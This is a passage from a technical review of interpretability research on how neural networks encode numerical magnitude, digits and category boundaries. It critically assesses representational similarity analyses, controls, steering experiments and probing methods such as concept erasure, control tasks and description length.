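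Using ranks also makes the mixed model stricter. Between 4 and 20, the longest distance within a category is 0.81 (from 4 to 9). With λ at 1, every pair that crosses the boundary ranks above every pair that does not, so the model predicts that 9 and 10 are further apart than 4 and 9. If a network has a purely continuous code, this prediction is wrong and the mixed model fits worse than the continuous one, so the expected gain is negative rather than zero.

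A significance test has to account for the fact that the 136 distances between the 17 numbers are not independent, because they share endpoints. The Mantel test does this by shuffling the numbers thousands of times and recomputing the correlation each time. It tests whether a model fits better than chance, but not whether it fits better than another model.

### Six language models at 10 and 100

Cacioli applied this procedure to six open models from five families, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Five were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and the sixth was the untuned base version of Llama-3-8B. Cacioli tested the boundary at 10 with the numbers 4 to 20, and the boundary at 100 with thirteen numbers from 70 to 130. Cacioli averaged over four carrier sentences, fixed λ at 1 in advance and focused on roughly the second half of each network, which the study calls the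 primary layers.

The table gives the average gain in ρ when the mixed model replaces the continuous one. The last three columns are controls.

| Model | At 10 | At 100 | At 150 | Hot/cold | Ordered nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | +0.017 | −0.062 | +0.012 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | +0.268 | +0.042 | −0.038 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.063 | +0.279 | +0.016 | −0.027 | +0.004 |
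| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | +0.162 | +0.012 | −0.009 | +0.017 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | +0.012 | −0.039 | +0.007 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | +0.032 | +0.305 | +0.016 | −0.069 | +0.004 |

The mixed model did better at both boundaries in every primary layer of all six models. Using straight-line distance instead of cosine distance for the boundary at 10 did not change this. The layers of one model share a residual stream, so agreement among 17 of them is much weaker evidence than 17 separate experiments would be. Agreement across five model families is stronger evidence than agreement among the layers of one model.

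The jump in the activations isn't necessarily several times larger at 100 than at 10, even though the gains are. The numbers from 70 to 130 span a log distance of only 0.62, against 1.61 for 4 to 20, so a jump of a given size disturbs their order more. The continuous model also had more room for improvement at 100, where its best correlations were 0.14 to 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 at 10.

A simpler measurement doesn't require choosing λ. Cacioli divided the length of the step from 9 to 10 by the average length of the other steps. A perfectly logarithmic code would give about 1.05. The ratios ran from 1.42 in Phi to 2.29 in Mistral, while the same calculation around 15 gave 0.92 to 1.07. This is probably the clearest evidence in the study that something happens at 10.

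Cacioli also ran a regression that predicted the distances between activations from log distance, then added whether the pair crossed the boundary. Crossing explained another 5 to 27 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The regression's significance tests treat the distances as independent, so their p-values are too small, but this does not affect the percentages.

In five of the six models, adding a fixed distance for each pair that crosses the boundary fitted better than adding an amount proportional to the pair's log distance. Results for the instruction-tuned Llama were split. The main direction in which the activations vary also turned by 82 to 90 degrees at 10. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the step from 9 to 10 seems to go mostly in a separate direction, as expected if the network represented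 magnitude on a graded scale and the number of digits separately.

### How well the controls work

The control at 15 is the most convincing. Cacioli took the numbers from 11 to 19, placed an artificial category boundary at 15, and found that the continuous model fitted better in all six networks. However, the control series has only 9 numbers, while the main one has 17. A stricter control would keep the numbers from 4 to 20 and test a boundary at every position, to see whether adding one improves the fit most at 10.

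All six models showed a gain at 150, which should also have shown no effect. Cacioli calls these gains negligible and far smaller than those at 10, but Llama's gain at 150 is about three quarters of its gain at 10, and Mistral's is 70 per cent. Even a gain of +0.012 needs an explanation, because a purely continuous code should give a negative value. Cacioli suggests leakage from the boundary at 100, but every number in the control series lies between 130 and 170, so it isn't clear what would leak.

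Cacioli tested whether order alone can produce a boundary by replacing the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the models had no information about the words' order, the gains ranged from −0.023 to +0.004. When a preamble listed the words in order, the activations became ordered too, and a small gain appeared at the position corresponding to 10. Cacioli describes this gain as 3 to 10 times smaller than the one for real numbers, but for Llama and Qwen the gain for real numbers was only about twice as large.

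The temperature control was meant to show whether a category in the language can create a boundary when the written form does not change. At the border between hot and cold, around 22 degrees, the continuous model fitted better on average in every network. This is weak evidence that the border leaves no trace in the activations. The series ran from −20 to 100 degrees, and the minus sign at one end or the third digit at the other could distort the distances. The logarithm is also undefined at zero and below, and Cacioli does not explain what replaced it there. People also disagree about where "hot" begins, and for classes that overlap this much, the theory of boundary expansion predicts a broad, low rise in sensitivity, which a model with a single jump could easily miss. Cacioli accepts that a sharper distinction, such as singular versus plural, would be a better test.

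Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. Several of them use d′, a standard measure of how well a subject tells two stimuli apart. This measure is uninformative when the subject makes almost no errors.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| H0: no gain at 15 or 150 | "Not falsified" according to Cacioli, but the gains at 150 contradict the wording |
| H1: the mixed model wins at most primary layers of most instruction-tuned models | Supported |
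| H2: higher d′ for pairs that cross the boundary | Could not be evaluated |
| H2b: discrimination at the boundary exceeds what identification predicts | Could not be evaluated |
| H3: confidence tracks accuracy better than d′ implies at the boundary | Could not be evaluated |
| H4: crossing explains variance beyond log distance | Supported |
| H5: confidence tracks accuracy more efficiently across the boundary | Could not be evaluated |
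| H6: temperature shows a comparable effect | Not supported |
| H7: base and instruction-tuned Llama have comparable geometry | Supported |
| H8: some models have the geometry but cannot identify the category | Supported according to Cacioli |

H1, H4 and H7 concern distances and have solid support in the models tested. Four hypotheses could not be evaluated, including all those that would have linked the distances to discrimination as studies of human listeners do.

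### Geometry without report

H8 depends on an identification task. Cacioli asked each instruction-tuned model to classify numbers as small or large, as single-digit or multi-digit, and as having one digit or two. With the last wording, which worked best, Gemma switched sharply at exactly 10 and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama's answers changed gradually without crossing 50 per cent, Phi's stayed near 50 per cent, and Mistral mostly chose an option by its position in the question. Cacioli calls the pattern in Gemma and Qwen "classic" categorical perception and that in the other models "structural", meaning that the distances show a boundary the model cannot report.

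A model that answers a question incorrectly may still have the category, because the wording or the answer format may be at fault. Only Qwen placed the boundary consistently across the three wordings. Mistral is the clearest example, since it can compare numbers but appears unable to with some prompts. In the boundary study, it was at least 99.9 per cent accurate at choosing the larger of two numbers. In Cacioli's study of magnitude, the same version of Mistral scored 50 per cent on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, always favouring one position, yet both models in that study scored at least 97 per cent on the comparison prompts in its intervention experiment.

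Cacioli also found no relationship between how sharply a model identified the boundary and how strong its geometry was (ρ = −0.14), but with six models, only a very strong correlation would be detectable. The claim that the split is a property of each model's architecture goes beyond the evidence, because the models also differ in training data and instruction tuning.

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, found a similar gap between internal information and answers in audio language models, with better evidence that the question's wording did not cause it. They altered speech recordings so that one property, such as volume or background noise, rose or fell over time, and asked the models which way it changed. Human annotators were right 94.4 per cent of the time and the best of five models 51.8 per cent, barely above chance. Rewording the question did not help. For volume and noise, linear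 probes could still recover the direction of change from the models' late layers, but for some other properties it became harder to recover with depth. A model can thus fail to report a change either because it has lost the information or because the information never reaches the answer, and the answers look the same in both cases.

### Behaviour and the causal test

In the main behavioural task, Cacioli asked the models 900 times which of two numbers was larger. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen made almost no mistakes, so Cacioli could not use d′ and instead measured confidence by the gap between the logits of the two answers. At equal log distances, the gap was larger for pairs that crossed the boundary in every model except Phi, where the difference was not significant. In the instruction-tuned Llama, for example, the average gap was 8.39 for crossing pairs and 7.77 for the others.

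These results suggest that the extra distance, or something that accompanies it, affects the answers. But a two-digit number is always larger than a one-digit number, so a model that also used the number of digits as a clue would be more confident about 8 and 12 than about 12 and 18, even though both pairs are the same log distance apart. The effect was also absent at the smallest log distances, where researchers testing human listeners would look for it first.

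The causal test used only the instruction-tuned Llama. Cacioli trained a linear probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then shifted the activations in the direction the probe had learned during the comparison task. Ten random directions served as controls.

| Layer | Change in confidence, category direction | Change, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
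| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The changes are given as absolute values, but the push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8, so the direction does not have one fixed effect on the rest of the network. The effect at layer 16 was about 35 times smaller than at layer 5. Cacioli concludes that the early layers perform the computation and that the boundary has little causal role in the later layers, where it is clearest.

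The early effect is convincing, since random directions did almost nothing. The conclusion about later layers is less secure because the size of the push varied with depth. Cacioli scaled it by the length of the probe's weight vector, which tends to shrink as the two groups of activations move apart. The residual stream also usually grows from layer to layer, so a push of the same size has less effect in later layers. The effect of the random directions fell ninefold between layers 5 and 27, as expected if the push was getting weaker. At layer 23, the category direction still had about 34 times the effect of a random one.

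Seventeen averages in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also easy to separate, and the probe separated them perfectly at every primary layer. Cacioli notes, about a similar probe for magnitude, that so few points do not determine a unique direction. The test therefore shows that one direction related to digit count can influence Llama's confidence from an early layer, but not that later layers use that direction as a representation of a number having two digits.

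### Written form or category?

The jump at 10 could also come from spelling, because 9 and 10 differ more in writing than 8 and 9 do. One measure of this difference is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. It is 1 between 8 and 9 and between 10 and 11, but 2 between 9 and 10 and 3 between 99 and 100.

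Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, showed that Levenshtein distance affects how language models judge numbers. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Log distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and adding Levenshtein distance raised this to about 73 per cent. Every number in this range was a single token, so token counts can't explain the result. Linear probes could also recover both distances from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Mixing the two distances can lead to wrong choices. The researchers asked models which of two concentrations was closer to a target. For example, with a target of 785, 791 is closer but 685 has more similar digits. In such cases, Llama-3.1-8B chose the number with more similar digits 37 per cent of the time, compared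 with only 0.02 per cent for GPT-4o.

A mixture of log distance and written similarity could explain most of the digit-boundary results without any category. It predicts a jump at 10, a larger one at 100, and none at 15, because any two numbers from 11 to 19 differ by one character. It might also explain the small gains at 150, since numbers on opposite sides of 150 always have different tens digits, while numbers on the same side sometimes share one. Cacioli did not include Levenshtein distance, a measure of written similarity, in the regression for the boundary, so it is unclear how much the boundary would explain after controlling for that similarity.

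Cacioli's strongest argument against an explanation based on tokens alone comes from Llama. Its tokenizer turns 9, 10, 99 and 100 into one token each, yet the mixed model still fits better. The gain is small at 10, but at 100 it is +0.319, the second largest of the six. Cacioli writes that the token count changes at 100 in every model, but the study's own list of token counts shows no change for Llama. This error makes the argument look weaker than it is, because Llama's result at 100 is much better evidence than its result at 10.

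Llama is also a problem for Cacioli's wider conclusion that a discontinuity in the input format is enough to create the boundary without learned categories. Llama's input doesn't show how many characters a number has, so whatever separates 99 from 100 in its activations must come from training, for example from the different contexts in which two-digit and three-digit numbers occur. The separation exists in the base model, before instruction tuning, but that model had already learned from a huge amount of text.

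These objections don't undermine the finding of extra distance at 10 and 100, or the conclusion that it doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. The evidence does not establish that the models treat "single-digit" as a category or that categories of meaning leave distances unchanged. The study is a single-author preprint, and its models are small by current standards, so even the basic result would benefit from replication on larger ones. A useful follow-up would write the same quantities in base 8, where the second digit appears at eight instead of ten. If the jump at ten moved to eight, written form would be the cause.

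### Colour and speech

Colours and sounds make it easier to vary a quantity without changing a written form. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, used RSA to compare eleven image networks with a model of how people name colours. The naming model, COLIBRI, is based on a survey of 2,496 people and gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories. Instead of adding a jump to a continuous model, Igali and Shamoi measured how well the naming model predicted a network's distances once they had removed the part that ordinary colour distance explains. With m for the network, f for the naming model and l for colour distance, this partial correlation is:

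p = (ρ(m,f) − ρ(m,l) · ρ(f,l)) / √((1 − ρ(m,l)²)(1 − ρ(f,l)²))

This measure doesn't require a guess about the size of a jump, and it allows for categories that blend gradually. For shaded spheres in 330 colours, the two networks trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images scored about 0.46, and none of the others scored above 0.28. Measures that assigned each colour to a single category found little difference among the eleven networks, so checking only for clusters would have missed the differences in their graded structure.

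The partial correlation controls only for the continuous distance that the investigator chooses. Igali and Shamoi controlled for distance in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception, but COLIBRI calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Networks that learn to reconstruct pixels might match COLIBRI because they represent those values well, rather than because they organise colours as people do. The networks also differed in training data and other respects, so Igali and Shamoi do not claim that the training objective caused the difference.

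Speech allows an even better control, since the same sound can belong to different categories in different contexts. Mandarin distinguishes words by pitch. When the previous syllable ends on a high pitch, listeners are more likely to hear an ambiguous syllable as the low-falling third tone, and when it ends on a low pitch they are more likely to hear the high-falling fourth tone. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested whether the speech network wav2vec 2.0 shifts its boundary in the same way. They generated about 13,700 continua of 14 steps from the fourth tone to the third, and measured how close each step's activations were to those of the two ends:

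similarity to tone 4 = 1 − D(X, T4) / (D(X, T4) + D(X, T3))

X is the syllable being tested, T4 and T3 are the ends of its continuum, and D is cosine distance. If context moves the category boundary, X's relative similarity to the two ends should change even though the syllable itself has not. In a version of the network trained only on unlabelled audio, the distances showed no shift at any layer. In a version trained further to transcribe Mandarin, a preceding first tone, which ends high, moved ambiguous syllables towards the third tone, as it does for listeners. The shift was much smaller than in people, and the second tone, which also ends high, did not have the same effect.

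Kirby and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell the two tones apart. The probes did respond to context, even in the version without transcription training, so the activations held some relevant information that the overall distances did not reflect. On syllables with no context, however, the probes did not show the normal switch from one tone to the other, perhaps because their training syllables came from whole sentences.

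## Probing for a scale and for a category

In the Mandarin experiment, the output of linear probes changed with context even in a version of the network whose overall distances did not shift. A distance combines all the dimensions of an activation vector, while a probe can pick out the one direction, among thousands of dimensions, that carries a property. This makes probes sensitive, but their results are easy to misread, because a network that encodes only magnitude will pass a test for a category, and one that encodes only a category can score well on a test for magnitude.

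### Three kinds of probe

To train a probe, an investigator runs a set of inputs through the network, records the activation vector h at one layer, and pairs each vector with the known value of the property. The network stays fixed, and only the probe learns. The linear versions need a weight vector w and one or more constants:

classification: probability of the category = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

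regression: estimated value = w·h + c

ordinal: level = 1 + the number of cut points below w·h

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained all three on essays by language learners. Examiners grade the learners' proficiency from A1 upwards. Linear regression treats the grades as equally spaced. The ordinal probe learns its cut points, so the step from B1 to B2 can take up more of the scale than the step from A1 to A2. A multiclass classification probe gives each grade its own weights, so the grades need not lie on one scale. The researchers also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks with a hidden layer, which can fit curves. The ordinal probe assumes a single scale, so its success cannot establish that the code is graded, since five tight clusters in order along a line would also give it a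 perfect score.

With thousands of weights, a probe can fit its training data by accident, so investigators test it on data they held back. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used 80 per cent of their examples for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for the final test. They chose ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ|w|² that discourages large weights. The usual score for regression is:

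R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. It can be negative on new data. Without held-out data, R² can be meaningless. For example, Cacioli fitted a magnitude probe to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer.

A good score on held-out data means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property for inputs like those tested. It doesn't show whether the network uses the property. A poor score is also inconclusive, because the score can depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) probed vision-language models for ordered labels. On a medical dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and true grades was 0.26 to 0.37 with a neutral prompt and about 0.76 when the prompt described the grading scale.

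### A scale that looks like a category, and the reverse

A network could represent the integers from 1 to 20, with a category boundary after 10, using either a graded code or a binary code. In the graded code, one activation equals the integer plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the binary code, one activation is 0 for integers up to 10 and 1 for those above.

| Test | Graded code | Binary code |
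|---|---|---|
| Classification, boundary after 10 | 96% | 100% |
| Classification, boundary after 7 | 96% | 85% |
| Classification, boundary after 5 | 96% | 75% |
| Regression over all 20 numbers | R² = 0.97 | R² = 0.75 |
| Regression within each half | R² = 0.89 | R² = 0 |

As with the gentle thermometer unit, a threshold can go anywhere on the graded code, and the investigator chooses where the classification probe puts it. Because of the noise, the probe can misclassify numbers right beside the threshold, but only those. Accuracy of 96 per cent at 10 is therefore no evidence that the network represents a category there.

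The binary code has no information about degree beyond which half a number is in. The best regression can do is to predict the mean of each half, 5.5 or 15.5. The variance that remains within each half is 8.25, while the total variance is 33.25, so:

R² = 1 − 8.25/33.25 = 0.75

Many readers would take the binary code's R² of 0.75 as good evidence of a magnitude scale. Rank correlation can mislead in the same way, since the code's predictions correlate with the true order at 0.87. *Latent Ordinal Evidence* reports rank correlations of 0.756 to 0.938 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and calls this strong ordinal evidence. But with five equally common grades, a code that separated only the lower two from the upper three would also reach 0.87. The results show that the models' activations carry considerable information about the order, but not that they distinguish every grade.

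### Testing inside, outside and away from the boundary

The simplest remedy is to fit the regression separately within each category, where a binary code cannot help predict the value. R² also falls when the range of values narrows, however. If the noise in the graded code has a standard deviation of 3, R² is 0.79 over all 20 numbers and 0.48 within each half, although the code is the same throughout. This code is barely distinguishable from the binary one over the whole range, but it is easy to distinguish within each half, where the binary code's R² is 0.

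The test should also use values that are absent from the training data. If the number 14 occurs in both sets, even in different sentences, a probe can learn to recognise 14 without learning anything about size. Accuracy can fall sharply between training and test. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) report that their probes for the nesting depth of brackets in code were at least 99 per cent accurate on training data but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on test data, where chance was about 9 per cent. They suspect that the probes relied on which bracket character was present.

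Probes can also be tested on new contexts. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan measured their probes' agreement with the examiners on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average over all probes was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture of nine collections, and 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training. On the left-out essays, the probes beat a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length by just 0.043. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that number probes trained on arithmetic templates did not generalize to ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

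An investigator can also hold out the numbers around the chosen boundary, so that the probe can't learn the boundary's exact position from the labels. Suppose the boundary falls after 10 and a classification probe trains only on 1 to 4 and 13 to 20. If the code is graded, the probe will put its cut roughly halfway across the gap, near 8.5, and misclassify 9 and 10. If the activations jump after 10, it will classify all the held-out numbers correctly.

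Moving the boundary to an arbitrary place corresponds to Cacioli's artificial boundary at 15 in the distance tests. In the table, the probe does equally well on the graded code with the boundary after 10, 7 or 5, but does worse on the binary code as the boundary moves away from the code's own. Accuracy needs a baseline because categories of unequal size are easier to guess. With the boundary after 5, the probe's 75 per cent on the binary code is what it would get by answering "above 5" every time.

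### Removing magnitude first

If a category is still decodable once magnitude has gone, the activations must contain something more than a position on a scale. Linear concept erasure is the usual tool. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change to the activations that leaves them with zero covariance with a chosen property. When the property's value z is known for each input, the formula for one activation x is ordinary regression:

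x′ = x − (Cov(x, z) / Var(z)) · (z − mean of z)

It predicts x from z, subtracts the prediction, and restores the mean. Another version of LEACE learns one fixed transformation from labelled examples, which can then be applied without labels.

With z = n, the formula subtracts 0.075 from the binary code for every step up the scale. The result falls from 0.71 at 1 to 0.04 at 10, jumps to 0.96 at 11, and falls again to 0.29 at 20. The jump remains, but the best single threshold now classifies only 14 of the 20 numbers correctly, because category and magnitude overlap so heavily that removing one damages the other.

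Erasing n in the same way from a purely graded code without noise, x = ln n, leaves a remainder that rises to a peak at 8 and then declines. The best threshold on this remainder classifies 15 of the 20 numbers correctly. The code contains no category, yet it scores higher than the binary code because the investigator removed the wrong scale. Erasing ln n would have left nothing. An investigator should therefore erase several plausible scales together, such as n and ln n, and repeat the test at other boundaries, because a genuine category should stand out at its own boundary.

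Zero covariance guarantees only that no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess can, a condition called linear guardedness. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, the activations can still depend on the property, and a nonlinear probe may recover it. The paper also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group, a difference that matters for the binary code. After erasure, the code's covariance with n is zero over all 20 numbers, but within each half the code falls linearly as n rises. A within-category regression would now recover n perfectly, because the erasure formula added n to a code that previously had no information about it within a category. The regressions within categories should therefore come before any erasure of this kind.

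The version with a fixed transformation cannot add information in this way, but it can delete too much. If a category is encoded along a single direction that correlates with magnitude, and no other direction in the activations does, the transformation has to remove that direction entirely. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case where the property to be erased had as many dimensions as the activations. Exact LEACE set the whole representation to zero, even though some of the covariances were small. Failure to decode a category after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the network had no category code.

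*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes two other erasure methods. RLACE trains a linear predictor against a transformation meant to make it fail, and SPLINCE removes one property while preserving the activations' covariance with a second. SPLINCE would be the wrong choice for removing magnitude before probing for the category. Even a graded code covaries with the category, and SPLINCE would preserve the covariance that the probe detects.

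*Conditional probing* (2021) measures information in the activations without editing them. It compares a probe that gets only a baseline variable with one that also gets the activations, and measures how much the activations reduce the cross-entropy. Magnitude is not a useful baseline for a category it fully determines, because the activations can add nothing. The method is better suited to the opposite question of whether activations carry information about a number's size beyond how many digits it has.

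### Control tasks and description length

Some of a probe's score can come from its own capacity to memorise. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts. A probe could do well on the control task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

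| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can learn nearly any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probe, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not do so reliably.

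For numbers, the control would assign each number to one of two categories at random. Twenty average vectors in 4,096 dimensions will almost certainly be linearly independent, so a linear probe could fit all of the roughly one million ways to divide them in two. Selectivity on those vectors would then be zero, and perfect separation at the real boundary would not be evidence that the network represents the category. The control also only works when the test numbers appeared in training, because a probe cannot predict the random label of a new number.

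*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that make each word easy to identify will help any probe memorise the labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses random labels but also compares its probe directions with random directions, and scales each comparison by how much the control scores vary.

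Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort: how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the labels in growing blocks. Both sides retrain the probe after each block and use it to compress the next:

length = t·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(i)(labels in block i + 1)

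Here t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and p(i) is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first i blocks. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it early, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger MLP. On ELMo's first contextual layer, it was 97.5 per cent accurate on the real tags and 91.9 per cent on the random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. On the layer below, which does not use context, accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7, but their description length was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173.

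Description length should also help find category boundaries, if an investigator computes it for every possible cut. On a graded code, a cut at 7 should take about as much data to learn as a cut at 10, because in both cases the probe needs examples close to the cut. On a categorical code, the probe could learn the real boundary from a few examples anywhere on each side, so the description length should be noticeably shorter there than at other cuts.

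### Magnitude or digits?

Researchers have used these probes to argue for two accounts of how language models represent numbers. In one, the activations encode a number's size, and in the other, they encode each digit separately.

Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, 1,000 for each length, and trained probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. R² was high at every layer, and an MLP probe did no better than a linear one. But at every layer, fewer than half of the probes' estimates were within 1 per cent of the true value.

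The high R² is weaker evidence than it appears. All lengths were equally common, so nearly all the variance in the logarithm comes from the number of digits. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a code that contained only the digit count would have an R² of about 0.99, although only about 1 per cent of its estimates would be within 1 per cent of the true value. In Zhu and colleagues' plot, the first layer looks much like this, with the estimates in horizontal bands, one per length. By layer 10 of the smaller Llama model, the plotted estimates follow the true values closely, which is good evidence that the model encodes magnitude within a given length.

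Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted logarithms, and a weighted sum recovered log magnitude. This fits well with the finding that models space numbers logarithmically, but the word "linearly" in their title has caused some confusion, and Cacioli presents the study as a rival to that finding. A supervised probe is generally a poor measure of spacing because training can select whichever direction best matches the target. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared a supervised method with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the numbers' values. Both methods put the numbers in order, but only principal component analysis showed the gaps shrinking as the numbers grew.

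One piece of evidence that language models represent numbers as digits is the kind of errors they make. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) had Llama 3 8B add between four and eight numbers. About 80 per cent of its wrong answers had a single incorrect digit, often not the last. A model adding noisy magnitudes should miss by a little, answering 831 or 834 when the sum is 833, but Llama was more likely to answer 633 or 823.

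They then fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000, trained probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. A separate probe for each digit position mapped the activations to a point on a circle, with the ten possible digits spaced evenly around it. From the fourth layer on, the probes recovered every digit of an unseen number correctly 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral. As a control, they trained probes to recover the digits of the same numbers in other bases. Accuracy in most bases was no higher than about 20 per cent, so the probes could not learn just any way of dividing up the number scale. Base 5 did better than most, probably because a number's last decimal digits determine its last digits in base 5.

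Levy and Geva also tried to read the whole value from one circle with 2,000 positions and succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. They took this as evidence against a direct code for value. But this is much harder than reading single digits, because neighbouring values on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, while neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on theirs. A network that represented size to a good approximation would fail this test.

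A probe for one kind of code can partly succeed when a network has only the other. Suppose a network represented 0 to 999 only as three separate circles, one per digit, with no direction for size. Linear regression on those circles would still predict the number's value with an R² of about 0.63, mostly through the hundreds digit, so a moderate R² for magnitude may come from digits alone. Digit probes would do less well on a single magnitude scale. The last digit starts again every ten numbers, so neither a linear nor a circular probe could read it off the scale. The success of the digit probes therefore requires something beyond magnitude. The two codes can also coexist, and Levy and Geva accept that the activations may hold several redundant representations.

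*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later supported the digit side on one point. Classification probes could recover the remainder after dividing a number by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the last digit. The paper also showed that periodic patterns in the activations are not enough for a probe to recover the remainder. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger pattern with period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but probes for its last digits performed at chance. The average activations for the ten digits were well separated, but numbers with the same last digit differed enough that the classes overlapped.

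Probes have since recovered the whole value of a number, contrary to the claim that this was impossible. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe built from waves of many different periods. It decoded the numbers' input vectors almost perfectly in several models, though OLMo 2 32B departed from the pattern. Štefánik and colleagues extended this to the later layers of six models reading ordinary text. Their probes chose among the values from 0 to 999 and were more than 90 per cent accurate in most settings, on numbers absent from training. A wave with period 10 carries the last digit, while one whose period is far longer than the range changes steadily with size. A code made of many waves can therefore represent both digits and magnitude, which removes much of the conflict between the two accounts.

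Even these probes can fail on some items. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all but one day of the week and tested it on the day left out, repeating this for each day, and then did the same for months. It recovered 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months, missing only Monday and January, the first in each list. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so the errors came from the probe.

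Numbers in different notations provide evidence for a magnitude code that goes beyond digits. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, mixed ordinary numerals such as 580 with scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10². A linear probe trained on both notations recovered log magnitude from Mistral-7B with an R² above 0.998. Probes trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.34. So the two notations share at least one direction for size, but training a probe on only one of them is unlikely to find it. On numbers in scientific papers, R² was 0.51.

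Yuchi and colleagues also trained a classification probe to tell which of two numbers was larger. When the numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent, comparing the regression probe's estimates of their sizes did no better than chance. The classification probe usually did better, and in four of the seven open models it was far more accurate than even a regression on the ratio of the two numbers. They infer that those models carry out the comparison internally. That is plausible, but training a regression probe reduces error across the whole range, while training a classifier mainly improves accuracy near the boundary, so the classifier would have some advantage even if the activations held only a graded difference.

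Two results provide weaker evidence than claimed about whether models encode numbers by size or by digits. Cacioli reports that log magnitude explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances between numbers, while digit count explains only 8 to 15 per cent, and takes this as evidence that Levy and Geva's digit codes are secondary. But digit count is a different property from digit identity, and 16 of the study's 17 multi-digit numbers end in zero, so it could hardly have detected a code for the last digit. On the other side, Bassi and Tomar obtained a test R² of only 0.54 to 0.69 for "numeric magnitude" in web text, after more than 0.93 in training. Their target was the logarithm rounded down to a whole number, which for whole numbers is the digit count minus one, so their result provides little evidence about whether the models encode size among numbers of the same length.

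There is strong evidence for digit codes in numbers up to about 2,000, and for approximate magnitude. It is less clear whether magnitude has its own directions or comes from the leading digits and the longer waves. One could test this by erasing the digits' circular codes and then running a regression among unseen numbers of the same length.

### What each pattern of results permits

Unless the table mentions training data, the scores are for held-out inputs.

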